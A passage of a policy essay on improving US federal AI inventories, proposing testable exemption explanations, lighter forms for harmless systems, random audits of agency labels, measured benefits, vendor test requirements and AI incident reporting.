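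Such explanations would probably have little effect if agencies could reuse one stock sentence, as the Justice Department did for its exemptions. OMB should instead ask for a fact that an auditor can test. For ICE's ELITE, that fact might be the share of addresses that officers confirm against another record before visiting. For a tool whose exemption relies on human review, Das and colleagues suggest that the agency state what evidence reviewers see, how much time and training they have, and whether they can reject the output.

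More questions would give agencies more work, on top of the AI requirements that GAO found in five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with little money, including those whose tools most affect poor people, may struggle to build the safeguards that richer agencies can afford. Das and Guha suggest a short core of questions for every system, with extra sections on matters such as risk and appeals. An email sorter might then need only an identifier, the responsible office, its stage and the date of the last update, instead of 23 general fields. Making harmless systems easier to list is the easiest way to encourage honest reporting.

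### Audits of a random sample

Random audits would cost more than changes to the form, but they would probably do the most to make entries accurate. They should cover systems labelled not high-impact as well as those labelled high-impact, since agencies choose the labels themselves. Suppose auditors drew 100 entries at random from those labelled not high-impact. If 3% of all such labels were wrong, the chance of finding no wrong label in the sample would be about 5% (0.97^100). A sample with no wrong labels would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 3% of all such labels were wrong, even if there were thousands of them.

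If each label took ten hours to check and each of the 45 high-impact systems took 300 hours to test, the programme would need about 14,500 hours a year, or eight full-time auditors. These hours are guesses, and testing medical or policing tools could take far longer, but even 30 auditors would be a small cost for a government with 3,611 listed uses. GAO or the inspectors general would have to run the programme, since OMB is also responsible for speeding up adoption.

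Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OMB, by contrast, lets federal agencies review their own AI.

Auditors would also need test results to check. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) mentions that guidance for banks recommends a firm-wide list of all models and their validations. An AI inventory could do the same by linking each high-impact entry to its latest test results, even if only auditors could open the link.

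### Measured benefits and incidents

In the expected-benefits field, OMB could replace the statement of what an agency hopes to gain with what the agency measured, the results before and after it introduced the tool, the dates, the method and the yearly cost. Agencies would choose the method from a list of controlled comparison, timed work, staff survey and no measurement. Under this rule, the UK's reported 26-minute saving from Copilot would have appeared as a survey result with no figure for the time taken before Copilot.

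These facts take minutes to report but can take months to produce, so requiring a trial for every tool that sorts email would be wasteful. A mandate could reasonably require them only for high-impact systems and for any saving that an agency announces in public or uses in a budget request. For other systems, an agency that does not want to measure could then avoid the work by not claiming a saving. Some real benefits would go unreported, but that seems better than repeating figures nobody can check.

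Much of the information would have to come from vendors, and open-ended questions do not reliably get it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, wrote a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI to governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) found that agencies were struggling to interpret the answers. An agency would do better to require a specific measurement in the contract, such as the error rate on 1,000 past applications that the agency chooses, and withhold payment until it has the result.

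US agencies already run public databases of fatal road crashes and of harmful reactions to medicines, which are good precedents for reporting AI incidents. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* found no government database of AI incidents in 2022, only volunteer projects that collected published reports. Reporting would take little work for most systems, because they would have no incidents to report. For the sorting tool, the agency would state how many applications the tool had sorted and how many decisions the agency had reversed after an appeal or complaint.

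Overseers may punish the agencies that count their errors most carefully. Suppose two agencies each sort 20,000 applications a year. The first reports 40 wrongful refusals and the second reports none. The second looks better, and a committee might call only the first to a hearing. But if auditors then checked 500 of the second agency's files and found three wrongful refusals, that rate would imply around 120 in all. A mandate to report incidents therefore needs to include random audits and milder treatment for agencies that find their own mistakes.
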